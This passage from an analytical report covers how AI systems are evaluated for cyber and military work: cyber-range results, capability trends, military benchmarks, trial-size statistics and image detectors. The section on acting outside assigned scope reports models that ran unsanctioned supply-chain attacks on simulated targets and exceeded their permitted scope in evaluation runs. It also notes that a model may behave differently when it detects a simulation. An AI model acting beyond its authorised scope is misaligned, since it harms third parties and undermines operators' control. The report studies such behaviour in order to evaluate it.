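The fine-tuned models mostly solved easy tasks. The 14-billion-parameter model solved 74 percent of the tasks from a high-school contest, but only 10 percent of those from a university-level contest.

Developers of closed models make similar changes without announcing a new model. AISI received two versions of Mythos Preview a short time apart. The newer one finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It also finished Cooling Tower, AISI's other range at the time, in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. Versions of one model normally share their pretraining, so a buyer who looked only at the name and the compute figure would have expected the same results from both.

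### How fast cyber ability is growing

AISI tracks progress with a time horizon, the length of task a model completes with a given probability, measured by the time a human expert would take. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, uses a success rate of 80 percent and a cap of 2.5 million tokens. Under those conditions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes.

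In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, counted from late 2024. Starting from 16 minutes, the horizon would reach about 45 minutes after a year at the first rate and 94 minutes at the second. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends, and AISI could not say whether they marked a new, faster trend.

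The estimate of 4.7 months stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is left out. It is weaker for the longest tasks, because only six take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes twelve. The newest models solved nearly all the long tasks, so the tests could no longer measure the limit of their ability. AISI timed human experts on a little over a third of all its tasks and relied on experts' guesses for the rest.

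The token cap also affects the trend. AISI keeps it low to compare new models with old ones, and acknowledges that this understates what the new ones can do. With the cap, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt. Without the cap, it also solved the sixth on every attempt.

AISI built harder ranges in response. The latest, Zero Energy, simulates a company network with stronger protections and no deliberately built route for the attacker. Mathur reports December 2026 results in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 that ran to the end. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it.

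According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run lasted 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra's lasted 42.6 hours and cost $429. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) gives just over five hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, probably the time for one fast run. A cap of 50 million tokens would have turned at least half of GPT-6.2 Astra's successful runs into failures.

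AISI calls these results a floor on what the models can do, because the models could do better with more tokens or better agent software. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against reading the results as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. Both statements hold because they concern different conditions. In the tests, AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, the network had no security staff to notice or respond, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended.

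A tester who sees twelve successes in twelve runs can also be 95 percent confident only that the success rate is above 78 percent. The evaluator needs a success rate of 995 in 1,000 for her alerts. To show that rate with the same confidence, the tester would have to see about 600 successes without a failure.

In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol on easy, medium and hard challenges but left most of the medium and hard ones unsolved. OpenAI reported a perfect score for GPT-6 Astra on ExploitBench, a public benchmark, but suspected that the problems had leaked into the training data, so it built a new set of 20 more recent ones. GPT-6 Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the new set, and used fewer tokens.

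### The lag of open-weight models

The parameters of an open-weight model are public, so anyone can fine-tune it, remove its safeguards and run it with any amount of compute. Defenders therefore want to know how long open models take to match the abilities of the best closed ones. Testers estimate this lag by finding a closed model with roughly the same abilities as an open one and counting the months between their releases.

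| Test | Open model | Closed model at about the same level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's narrow tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| AISI's narrow tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI's ranges | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | almost 7 months |
| AISI's ranges | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | over 7 months |

AISI estimates overall that open models lag closed ones by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. It considers its cyber ranges weaker evidence because it has so few of them. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry separately estimates from Epoch AI's index of cyber ability that the newer GLM-5.3 trails the closed models by 6 to 7 months.

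A lag measured in months can hide a large gap in ability when the leading models are improving fast. In July, CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for AI testing, and AISI jointly evaluated the Chinese model Kimi K3. It reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the strongest American models. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, while the strongest American models did so in 20 of 41 tasks on average. But Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, which may be enough for an attacker who can keep trying.

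A later test by the evaluation company Vals found a smaller gap. An open DeepSeek model achieved 73 percent of the objectives in two simulated break-ins and a restricted OpenAI model achieved 81 percent, according to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*. In the harder scenario, the OpenAI model met 27 of 31 objectives and the DeepSeek model met 21. An attempt cost $2 to $3 with the DeepSeek model and $17 to $46 with the OpenAI model, so a user could make several attempts with DeepSeek's weaker model for the price of one with OpenAI's.

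### Whether compute adds anything

Once an evaluator knows how well a model does on general tests, its training compute probably tells her little more about its cyber ability. The reason is that compute, general ability and release date have all risen together, so each of them seems to predict cyber scores when taken alone. To find out what compute adds, a researcher has to compare models that match in general ability but differ in compute. The partial correlation does this statistically:

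r = (r_CS − r_CG × r_GS) / √((1 − r_CG²) × (1 − r_GS²))

C is the logarithm of compute, S the cyber score and G the general score, and each r on the right is an ordinary correlation between two of them. In an invented example, compute correlates with the cyber score at 0.80 and with the general score at 0.85, and the two scores correlate at 0.90. The partial correlation between compute and the cyber score is then only 0.15, so compute accounts for about 2 percent of the variation in cyber scores that the general score leaves unexplained. Any set of models in which all three rise together will give a similar result.

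A researcher cannot get the real values from the government trends, because they plot performance against time, not compute. AISI plots its time horizons against release dates. CAISI combines each model's results into one score and plots that over time. A 400-point increase in the score means a tenfold rise in the odds of solving a task (from 50 to 91 percent, for example). For the leading closed models, a researcher would also have only rough estimates of training compute.

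General ability seems to predict knowledge of computer security. Scores on MMLU's computer security questions follow the overall MMLU score almost exactly. But those questions test knowledge, like the military cyber questions in the next section, and an agent also has to act on what it knows. A single general score also can't predict rankings on every cyber test, because the rankings sometimes disagree. In AISI's April evaluation, GPT-5.5 passed 71.4 percent of expert-level tasks and Mythos Preview 68.6 percent, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. On The Last Ones, however, the newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded twice as often as GPT-5.5.

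The Qwen3 models in *Cyber-Zero* share a release date and training text, which allows a small comparison by compute. Going from 8 to 32 billion parameters took four times the compute and raised the share of solved tasks by about 9 points before fine-tuning and 10 points after it. Compute therefore helps predict scores within a family even when the release date is fixed. Three models are too few to support a stronger conclusion, and on the hardest of the three benchmarks, before fine-tuning, the 14-billion-parameter model solved 5 of 40 tasks while the 32-billion one solved 2. A later release date did not guarantee a better score either, since Qwen2.5-32B, an older model of the same size, solved 75 of the 323 tasks before fine-tuning, compared with 71 for Qwen3-32B.

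An evaluator who has two sizes of one model and no test results should expect the larger to do better. But if she can run even a modest set of cyber tasks on both, at the budget she intends to use, she should give those results far more weight than the compute figures.

### Acting outside the assigned scope

A model that is very good at cyber tasks may still be unfit for use because it takes unauthorised actions. In AISI's September 2026 evaluation, *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack on simulated targets outside its assigned scope in 29.2 percent of runs. The rate was 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

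AISI had switched off the filters that normally block such activity. It acknowledges that a model may behave differently if it detects signs of a simulation. The rates depend both on whether a model goes outside its scope and on whether it can then finish the attack. GPT-6 Astra's higher rate may therefore partly reflect its greater skill, though AISI also found that it engaged in several kinds of unsanctioned activity more often than the older models.

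OpenAI's own test put the two models in the opposite order. OpenAI gave them very hard or impossible tasks and checked whether they went beyond the permitted targets. It reports that, without its product safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 percent of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. OpenAI also found about half as many serious warnings for GPT-6 Astra in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks. Both organisations may have measured correctly. How often a model leaves its scope seems to depend heavily on the task and the instructions, so the rate in one test is a poor guide to the rate in another. An independent result deserves more weight than a developer's claim about its own product, but neither test involved a military network.

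The problem also occurs outside tests designed to provoke it. After an incident in 2026, AISI reviewed 122 runs of its cyber evaluations and found that models had acted beyond the permitted scope in 10 of them. These were one of the 35 runs with GPT-5.6 Sol and nine of the 43 with Anthropic's Mythos 5.

Scores on capture-the-flag tasks or a range would not have revealed these rates, because those tests award points for reaching the goal. The evaluator therefore has to add a second claim to the one about missed intrusions, for example that the system never changes a setting or contacts another machine without an analyst's approval. She would have to test that claim with the permissions, instructions and token budget the system will have at the ministry. She can also make the claim easier to meet by giving the system read-only access to the logs, which limits what it can do whichever model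 it uses.

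## Testing language models for military work

In the cyber tests, a program could check whether the model had captured the flag. Much military work has no answer that a program can check, and the evidence an evaluator needs depends on the job.

Doctrine questions are about what the official manuals prescribe, such as how a medic should prevent disease in a camp. The correct answer is in print, so testers can compare a model's answer with it, and a doubtful user can look it up. A staff planning task has many acceptable answers, so testers have to check that a plan is lawful and that the unit has the troops, fuel and time to carry it out. Advice on a decision is useful only if people decide better with it, so testers have to compare the decisions of officers who get the advice with those of officers who don't.

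Three of the four studies below mainly test military knowledge and language, and the fourth tests planning. None compared the decisions officers make with and without a model's help. The overnight alert job is closest to helping someone make decisions, because what the system selects determines what the analyst sees.

### The US Army's early tests

*Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Open-Source Large Language Models for the Army Domain* (Ruiz and Sell, 2024) describes how the US Army's Research and Analysis Center came to build its own model. The center's analysts had used an open model with 3 billion parameters to summarise documents on classified networks, but it performed poorly on Army jargon and descriptions of equipment.

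The centre then built three generations of a model called TRACLM. For the third, it turned more than 4,300 unclassified Army publications into about 500,000 questions and answers, added about 300,000 general ones, and fine-tuned a model with 7 billion parameters on the mixture. It also built a set of five tests called MilBench. Four are language exercises on military text, such as deciding whether one sentence follows another. The fifth has 577 exam questions from the US Military Academy and an Army staff college.

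TRACLM beat Mixtral, a general model with about eight times as many parameters, on three of the five tests. One of those wins, on judging whether a sentence paraphrases a paragraph, is weak evidence of Army knowledge because Mixtral may have had trouble with the format. Mixtral scored only 44 percent, which is worse than guessing if "yes" and "no" are equally common.

The exam questions measure knowledge more directly. TRACLM scored 69.9 percent on them, 9 points more than the chat version that the French company Mistral made from the same base model. But Mixtral scored 70.3 percent, and Meta's newer Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters and no Army fine-tuning, scored 72.9 percent. With only 577 questions, the differences among TRACLM, Mixtral and Llama 3 are too small to rank them. Fine-tuning helped, but a newer general model of about the same size did at least as well.

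### EdgeRunner 20B and GPT-5

A year later, EdgeRunner AI claimed that a small military model could match one of the best general models. In *EdgeRunner 20B*, FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b on 1.6 million questions and answers drawn from military documents and websites. They compared the fine-tuned model with GPT-5 on four sets of questions, with both models set to low, medium or high reasoning effort. The table gives the results for EdgeRunner 20B.

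| Test | Questions | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combat arms (mainly infantry) | 180 | Tie | Tie | Win |
| Combat medicine | 446 | Tie | Tie | Loss |
| Cyber operations | 142 | Tie | Tie | Tie |
| General military knowledge | 5,000 | Loss | Win | Win |

That makes three wins, two losses and seven ties. FitzGerald and colleagues describe the result as parity, but they counted a tie whenever the p-value was 0.05 or higher. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the two models were equally good. A tie can therefore mean either that the models are equally good or that the test was too small to detect a difference.

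On the cyber questions at medium effort, EdgeRunner 20B made 39 percent more errors than GPT-5, with a p-value of 0.42. Under a normal distribution, that p-value puts the difference at about 0.81 standard errors, so one standard error is 39/0.81, or about 49 percentage points. The 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from 56 percent fewer errors than GPT-5 to 135 percent more. This range is too wide to call the models equal, since it includes EdgeRunner 20B making more than twice as many errors as GPT-5.

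FitzGerald and colleagues did not publish absolute scores, but these can probably be reconstructed from their percentages. Each model answered the 142 questions three times, giving 426 answers, and the testing software gives half a mark for a partly correct answer. If GPT-5 lost 11.5 marks and EdgeRunner 20B lost 16, their scores were 97.3 and 96.2 percent. The other four cyber results also correspond to whole or half marks on this assumption. Both models probably did very well, and the comparison depends on a few marks.

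To show that two models are equal for practical purposes, testers decide how large a difference they would tolerate, then ask enough questions for the difference's whole confidence interval to fit within that limit. With 142 questions, they would usually miss a real difference of the observed size. They would need about 1,700 questions for an 80 percent chance of detecting it.

With twelve comparisons, some of the wins and losses could also be due to chance. A standard correction divides the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by twelve, giving 0.0042, and only one win and two losses meet it. The correction is strict, especially since the three effort settings share the same questions, but it shows how little evidence there is that either model is better overall.

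All the researchers worked for the company that sells the model. They keep the questions secret for national security reasons, though they offer US military members and civil servants an audit. Another language model graded the answers. Only the cyber questions came entirely from a human expert, a former Army cyber specialist. The company produced the other three sets with a version of the software that had written the model's training data, and three Army officers checked them. The team removed questions that closely matched the training data, but the fine-tuned model may still have learned the style of answer that the grading model scored highly.

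It is also unclear from the study how much the military training helped, because FitzGerald and colleagues don't report how the original gpt-oss-20b scored on the military questions. They compare the original and fine-tuned versions only on general benchmarks, where fine-tuning did not clearly lower scores except in school mathematics at low reasoning effort.

A buyer may still have good reasons to choose the smaller model. It runs on a laptop, so it keeps working when an enemy cuts the network, and secret documents never have to leave the building. Different Apple laptops ran gpt-oss-20b at 23 to 95 tokens per second. A unit might reasonably accept a somewhat higher error rate for those benefits, provided it knew the rate.

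The cyber set covers incident response and threat intelligence, but its published sample question is about how ethical hacking makes an organisation more resilient, and a good general answer gets full marks. The evaluator's system has to decide whether a single log entry indicates an intrusion, and the test provides no evidence of how well it can do that.

### SALUTE and the effect of adaptation

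*SALUTE* (Park, In and colleagues, 2026) gives a much clearer account of what military training adds. The researchers worked at two South Korean universities and the defence company Hanwha Systems, which supplied most of the funding. They trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model in three stages: continued pretraining on about 107 million tokens of US military publications, fine-tuning on questions and answers, and training on pairs of better and worse answers.

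The benchmark has 973 multiple-choice questions and 2,638 that require a written answer, all about public doctrine or defence news. Another model marked the written answers for correctness, completeness, relevance and overall quality.

| Model | Multiple choice | Written answers (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B base model | 72.0% | 56.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 77.3% | 55.2 |
| Qwen3-8B with document search | 80.9% | 60.4 |
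| Qwen3-30B | 78.1% | 62.8 |
| Adapted 8B model | 86.0% | 64.5 |
| GPT-5 | 92.2% | 72.3 |

The adapted model scored 14 points higher on multiple choice than its base model. The ordinary Qwen3-8B, which Alibaba had already trained to follow instructions, is a more sensible comparison for a buyer, and the adapted model beat it by just under 9 points. Giving the ordinary model a search tool for military documents raised its score by 3.6 points without further training, but each answer then took about ten times as long.

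Park and colleagues also left out individual stages to see what each contributed:

| Training after the base model | Multiple choice |
|---|---|
| None | 72.0% |
| Military text only | 78.5% |
| Fine-tuning only | 80.3% |
| Military text, then fine-tuning | 85.1% |
| Fine-tuning, then answer pairs | 84.6% |
| All three | 86.0% |

On its own, the military text added 6.5 points. When the model also went through the other two stages, it added only 1.4 points, a difference that could be due to chance on a test of 973 questions. The model learns some of the same things in different stages, so the gain can't be divided into fixed shares. Some of the improvement also came from a large set of general instructions in the fine-tuning mixture. Without them, the model scored 81.6 percent after that stage instead of 85.1.

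Park and colleagues stress that their model beat the larger Qwen3-30B and suggest that adaptation can improve performance more than scale can. The comparison is misleading if readers take "larger" to mean more training compute, because pretraining Qwen3-30B took only about 40 percent as much compute as pretraining the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Before adaptation, the two models scored less than a point apart on multiple-choice questions.

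As with the fine-tuned cyber models, the extra training barely changed the total compute. It took about 166 hours of chip time on Nvidia B200 chips. At their rated speed of about 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP per second, that is 1.3 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a thousandth of the base model's pretraining compute. (This leaves out the compute used to write the training questions.)

The benchmark has weaknesses. A Qwen3-30B model wrote both the questions and the fine-tuning data, so the adapted model may have learned patterns in the Qwen model's writing. GPT-5 then filtered the questions, keeping about 12 percent of the multiple-choice candidates, partly by checking whether the marked answer was correct. This may favour questions on which GPT-5's own answer matches the answer key.

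Some news questions test knowledge of recent events. In one, the unadapted Qwen3-8B denied that there was a Secretary Hegseth and named his predecessor instead. But knowledge of recent events cannot explain all of the adapted model's gain, because that model also improved on all four kinds of doctrine question.

Five practitioners from a defence company checked 400 questions and accepted them all, though a question could fail one criterion, such as freedom from factual errors, and still pass. In a separate check, two people with defence experience graded 100 written answers from each of three models and gave the adapted model 55.6 out of 100 for correctness. That score is closer to officers' experience than the 86 percent on multiple-choice questions, because officers do not normally have four answers to choose from. Park and colleagues limit the model to research and rule out its use in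 real operations.

### WARBENCH and military planning

*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model playing a commander can draft a plan that respects the laws of war. Its 136 scenarios are based on conflicts since 1945, with the names of countries, places and people removed.

In one scenario, rebels in a six-storey building have cut the government's supply route. If the building collapsed, it would fall on the crowded maternity hospital behind it. The government force has four tanks with 18 shells between them. The plan generated by the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 was to trick the rebels with a false radio message, and it barred the tanks from firing at the building. The response included a long explanation of how this protected the hospital.

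Li and colleagues found serious faults in the plan. It turned 250 ordinary infantrymen into 125 sniper teams and had them shoot at fuel cans on rebel vehicles, which could have set off an explosion next to the hospital. A keyword test for "proportionality" and "civilians" would have missed these faults. The answer also shows why high scores on doctrine are weak evidence of planning ability, since it included the relevant rules but the plan was still dangerous.

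Li and colleagues scored plans from 0 to 1 on choice of targets, use of forces, timing and protection of the unit's own troops. They also counted how many of a scenario's legal constraints each plan met.

| Model | Plan quality, open terrain | Plan quality, urban | Legal compliance | Refused to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 92.0% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 0.91 | 0.74 | 88.5% | 18.4% |
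| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.88 | 0.71 | 85.0% | 10.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.85 | 0.64 | 82.2% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.83 | 0.63 | 79.0% | 2.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.79 | 0.59 | 75.6% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.36 | 0.13 | 38.5% | 0.7% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 0.39 | 0.16 | 35.0% | 1.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.33 | 0.11 | 31.0% | 1.5% |

Every model did worse in cities, where civilians and protected buildings complicate planning. A buyer who expects urban fighting would not see this in an average over all terrain. The best model still broke 8 percent of the legal constraints, which supports Li and colleagues' conclusion that these models were not ready to make tactical decisions unsupervised.

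The compliance figures aren't strictly comparable because they seem to cover only the scenarios that each model answered. The three closed models refused all the scenarios connected with the Arab-Israeli conflict but none of those set in the former Soviet Union, although the violence was similar. A commander who relies on a model needs to know in advance which kinds of scenario it will refuse.

### Why the small models did badly

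The three small models come from three companies, and their compliance scores are within 8 points of one another. The weakest large model scores 37 points higher than the best small one. One company's methods therefore cannot explain the gap. Age might explain part of it, since Phi-3 Mini and Llama 3.2 date from 2024 and the best large models date from 2026.

The fairest comparison is between the two Qwen3.5 models, which share a developer and a generation. Qwen3.5-397B complied with 79.0 percent of the constraints and Qwen3.5-4B with 38.5 percent. Size, or something that comes with it, clearly matters. But the larger model may also have had more training compute and different post-training, and it ran on a company's servers while the smaller one ran on a gaming laptop, so comparing one pair of models cannot separate the effects of these differences.

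Post-training remains the least tested explanation. Li and colleagues did not fine-tune any of the small models on military planning. In the SALUTE study, additional training raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score on doctrine questions by 14 points, so a small model trained to draft lawful plans might also do much better than these three. It might equally learn to write plans that quote the law but still include shooting at the fuel cans. Testing this would require scoring the same small model on the scenarios before and after such training.

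More inference compute did not close the gap. When Qwen3.5-4B reasoned before answering, its compliance rose from 38.5 to 42.4 percent. The average gain across the five models that could do this was 3.8 points.

Li and colleagues also tested quantisation, which stores each parameter with fewer bits so that a model needs less memory. The small models normally used 16 bits per parameter.

| Model | 16-bit compliance | 8-bit compliance | 4-bit compliance |
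|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 38.5% | 27.0% | 14.5% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 35.0% | 23.5% | 12.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 31.0% | 19.0% | 7.5% |

At 4 bits, the models lost between 62 and 76 percent of their compliance, though their training compute had not changed. A supplier who installs the 4-bit version therefore can't rely on tests of the 16-bit one. The loss may be smaller for some models. EdgeRunner 20B also stores most of its parameters in about 4 bits, in a format that OpenAI had used for the original model. It still did well on military questions, but nobody has tested it on these scenarios.

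In a further experiment, Li and colleagues removed sentences from the scenarios. Claude Opus 4.6's overall quality score fell from 0.84 to 0.74 when 40 percent of the sentences were missing, and to 0.52 when 60 percent were. Contradictory reports lowered the score more than missing sentences did, to 0.48 when 40 percent of the information was in conflict. The models tended to pick one report and ignore the other, or to base the whole plan on the number of troops.

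That behaviour is worrying, but the falling score does not measure it well. Any planner would do worse without most of the facts, and no officers took the test for comparison. The scoring rules also reward a plan that identifies every priority target, but the best response to an incomplete briefing may be to ask for more information. A better test would give credit for recognising what is missing.

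Three of the nine models also served as judges, so each graded its own plans along with the others', using checklists written by military law experts. On 27 cases that human experts had also judged, five models agreed with the experts 89 percent of the time on average with the checklist and 71 percent without it. Claude Opus 4.6 agreed on 25 of the 27. In the other two, it missed violations, out of what must have been 14. With so few cases, its true rate of agreement could be from about 77 to 98 percent. Judging errors could explain the 3.5-point gap between Claude and GPT-5.4 Pro, but the gap between large and small models is far too wide for that.

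### Claims that a trial can disprove

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) that AI models in military use should meet the same risk thresholds as other safety-critical and defence systems. They object that AI companies have replaced established safety methods with vaguer ones. In the established approach, claim-based assurance, an assessor starts with what the system must do and asks for evidence that it does so, rather than trying to interpret a score.

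For the overnight alerts, the main claim is that the system flags at least 995 of every 1,000 genuine intrusions on this network. The assessor breaks this into smaller claims that can be checked separately: the system receives the logs from every machine; the intrusions in the trial resemble those the ministry expects, including new ones; the analyst notices a flagged alert in time; and nobody has tampered with the training data. For each claim, the assessor decides in advance what result would disprove it. A high mark on doctrine questions would not support any of these claims.

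Supporters of decision aids can reply that this standard of near-perfect accuracy suits a missile better than an assistant. A wrong answer about doctrine does no harm if an officer checks it against the manual. If a system gives 4 wrong answers in 100 and its users catch nine in ten of them, only 4 answers in 1,000 are wrong and go unnoticed. Demanding near-perfect answers from the system could keep a useful tool away from people who now search through thousands of pages.

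The reply is good for work that people actually check, but the nine-out-of-ten figure is a claim about how tired officers perform under pressure, and it needs its own trial. Human review also can't correct errors that nobody sees. An analyst who checks only the flagged alerts can correct false alarms, but not intrusions that the system has dismissed. The evaluator can therefore accept a looser standard for false alarms than for missed intrusions, unless analysts also regularly check a sample of the dismissed alerts.

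US test rules also require more than benchmark scores. Federal law defines an operational test as a field test, under realistic combat conditions, to determine whether equipment is effective and suitable for typical military users. The Defense Department's 2023 directive on autonomy in weapon systems (3000.09) required such systems to work as expected against opponents who adapt. It exempted cyber tools, so it would not have covered the alert system. In December 2024 the department issued a separate manual (5000.101) on operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems.

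### How many trials a claim needs

The evaluator had a second claim, that the system never changes a setting or contacts another machine without approval. No trial can prove "never", but it can put a limit on the rate. Suppose the system handles 3,000 test alerts without one unauthorised action. If its true rate were p, the probability of this result would be

(1 − p)^3,000

If the true failure rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of seeing no failures in 3,000 trials would be 0.999^3,000, or just under 5 percent. Higher rates would make that result less likely, so an evaluator who sees no failures can say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000. In general, after zero failures in n trials, the evaluator can say with the same confidence that the rate is below about 3/n.

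A single failure in the 3,000 trials would raise the limit to about 1 in 630, and the tester would then need about 4,750 trials in total to support the original claim. She has to fix the number of trials beforehand, because anyone who keeps testing until the result looks good will eventually get a good result.

By the same approximation, the published tests could establish little about rare failures. A perfect score on the 142 cyber questions would support only an error rate below about 2 percent, and the same limit would apply to a model that broke no law in any of the 136 scenarios. A perfect score on SALUTE's 973 multiple-choice questions would support a rate below about 0.3 percent, but only for questions of that kind.

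A low failure rate can also allow many failures. If the network produces 20,000 alerts a night, 1 unauthorised action per 1,000 alerts would mean 20 a night.

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and representative. If 3,000 alerts come from only 30 attacks, and the alerts from each attack are nearly identical, the system may handle them all the same way. The evaluator then has closer to 30 trials, and can conclude only that the failure rate is below about 10 percent. To meet her standard of 995 in 1,000, she therefore needs about 600 intrusions from different attacks. Few ministries have records of that many, so her staff would have to stage most of them, and a real attacker will look for a method they did not think of.

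The count also restarts when the supplier changes the model, its compression or its instructions, so the ministry's contract should require notice of every change and allow time for a new trial.

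## Testing image recognition for surveillance and targeting

Armed forces also use software that finds ships, vehicles or people in pictures from satellites and drones. Training compute predicts the fitness of these systems even less well than it does for language models. Many of them learn from a narrow set of pictures and must be small enough to run on a computer aboard a drone or vehicle, however much compute the developer has. Defense One's *Is 'Big AI' beating 'small AI'* describes the US Defense Department as pursuing both large models that need enormous computing resources and small ones that keep working without a connection.

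The most accurate model is often not the one in use. *Open-Source Assessments of AI Capabilities* (Gupta, Walker and colleagues, 2024) notes that newer designs beat the YOLO family of models by at least 17 percent on a standard benchmark. Industry still mostly uses YOLO because the newer designs are harder to train and do not suit small onboard computers.

### The training compute of a public detector

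An object detector draws a box around each object it recognises and gives the box a label and a confidence score. The 6ND rule does not work for detectors because they apply the same weights at thousands of positions in a picture. Ultralytics, which makes the YOLOv8 detectors, lists 68.2 million parameters for the largest version, YOLOv8x, and 257.8 billion operations for one picture 640 pixels wide. That is almost 3,800 operations per parameter, compared with 2 per parameter for each token in a language model.

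Correcting the model again costs twice as much as the forward pass, so

C = operations per picture × 3 × pictures × passes through the data

COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs with 80 kinds of object labelled, has about 118,000 training pictures. *Real-Time Object Detection Meets DINOv3* (2025) lists 500 passes through them for YOLOv8x. The training compute is therefore 2.578 × 10^11 × 3 × 118,000 × 500, or about 4.6 × 10^19 FLOP. Ultralytics' published measuring tool counts a multiplication and the addition after it as one operation. If the company did not double that count for its listed figure, the total is about 9 × 10^19 FLOP.

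Training a useful image detector can take roughly 5 × 10^19 to 10^20 FLOP. The general reporting threshold in the 2023 US order, 10^26 FLOP, is one to two million times as high. A single A100 chip running at its rated speed could do the lower amount in under two days. GPT-3 models needed over 400 times that lower amount before they began to get three-digit sums right, so the same compute can produce a useful detector or a language model that can't do those sums.

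A model running onboard is limited by the computation each picture requires. At 30 pictures a second, YOLOv8x would perform as many operations in 68 days of continuous video as it did in training.

Within the YOLOv8 family, compute predicts accuracy. The table uses the formula above and adds DEIM-M, a newer detector trained for 90 passes through COCO. Scores range from 0 to 100.

| Detector | Training compute (FLOP) | Overall score | Small objects | Large objects |
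|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8s | 5.1 × 10^18 | 44.9 | 25.7 | 61.0 |
| YOLOv8m | 1.4 × 10^19 | 50.2 | 32.0 | 66.4 |
| YOLOv8l | 2.9 × 10^19 | 52.9 | 35.3 | 69.8 |
| YOLOv8x | 4.6 × 10^19 | 53.9 | 35.7 | 70.7 |
| DEIM-M | 1.8 × 10^18 | 52.7 | 35.3 | 69.5 |

DEIM-M comes within 0.2 points of YOLOv8l with about a sixteenth of the compute, not counting any earlier training on other images. An evaluator who ranked all five models by compute would put DEIM-M last.

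The score is mean average precision, or mAP. Precision is the share of a detector's boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that it finds. Lowering the confidence needed to report a box usually raises recall and lowers precision. Average precision summarises that trade-off for one kind of object, and mAP is the mean over all kinds. A box counts as correct if it overlaps the true box by a required amount. The COCO score averages the results for requirements from 50 to 95 percent overlap. YOLOv8x scores 53.9 on that measure but 71.0 when only 50 percent overlap is required, so a buyer has to check which requirement a supplier used.

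### The Zhousidun ship pictures

Gupta and Reddie use two examples to argue that small military systems can be dangerous, but their summary of both suggests more evidence of performance than the original sources contain. One example is Zhousidun, a Chinese dataset of 608 pictures of American and allied warships, with boxes around their radars and missile launchers. Gupta and Reddie write that it was meant to train a model to identify and target these parts.

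In the 2024 study, which both men also worked on, the team was more cautious about the dataset's origin. They found it on a public website in August 2023 and traced it to an account that seemed to belong to ShanghaiTech University. They could not tell who had made the dataset, whether an academic, a navy computer scientist or an undergraduate hoping to impress employers. The pictures came from the open internet, and the satellite views were low-quality screenshots from Google Earth.

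Gupta and colleagues trained YOLOv8l on the dataset, then tested it on the dataset's test images and on computer-generated images of a destroyer at sea. They counted a predicted box as correct if it overlapped the labeled box by at least 50 percent.

| Test pictures | mAP | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhousidun's own test set | 0.926 | not given | not given |
| Generated, all angles | 0.45 | 0.26 | 0.87 |
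| Generated, from the side and above | 0.49 | 0.31 | 0.86 |
| Generated, from almost overhead | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.92 |

The same trained model produced every row, so its training compute cannot explain the differences. Over all angles, it would find about 26 of every 100 radars and launchers, with about 4 false detections. From almost overhead, its worst angle, it found only 18 in 100, but its precision was highest there. A supplier who quoted only precision could therefore present that angle as the best.

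Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has limited value for targeting and that a military would be unlikely to field it. But their test shows that someone with a few hundred public pictures and little compute can train a detector that works well on similar pictures. The Chinese armed forces presumably have better pictures, so the test does not establish what they can do.

The drop from 0.926 to 0.45 could also have more than one cause, since the viewing angles were different and the pictures were artificial. Comparing the last two rows gives better evidence about angle, because both sets of pictures came from the same artificial scene. That scene contained one stationary ship in moderate seas, and the reported comparison did not vary the sensor, the weather or the ship's appearance.

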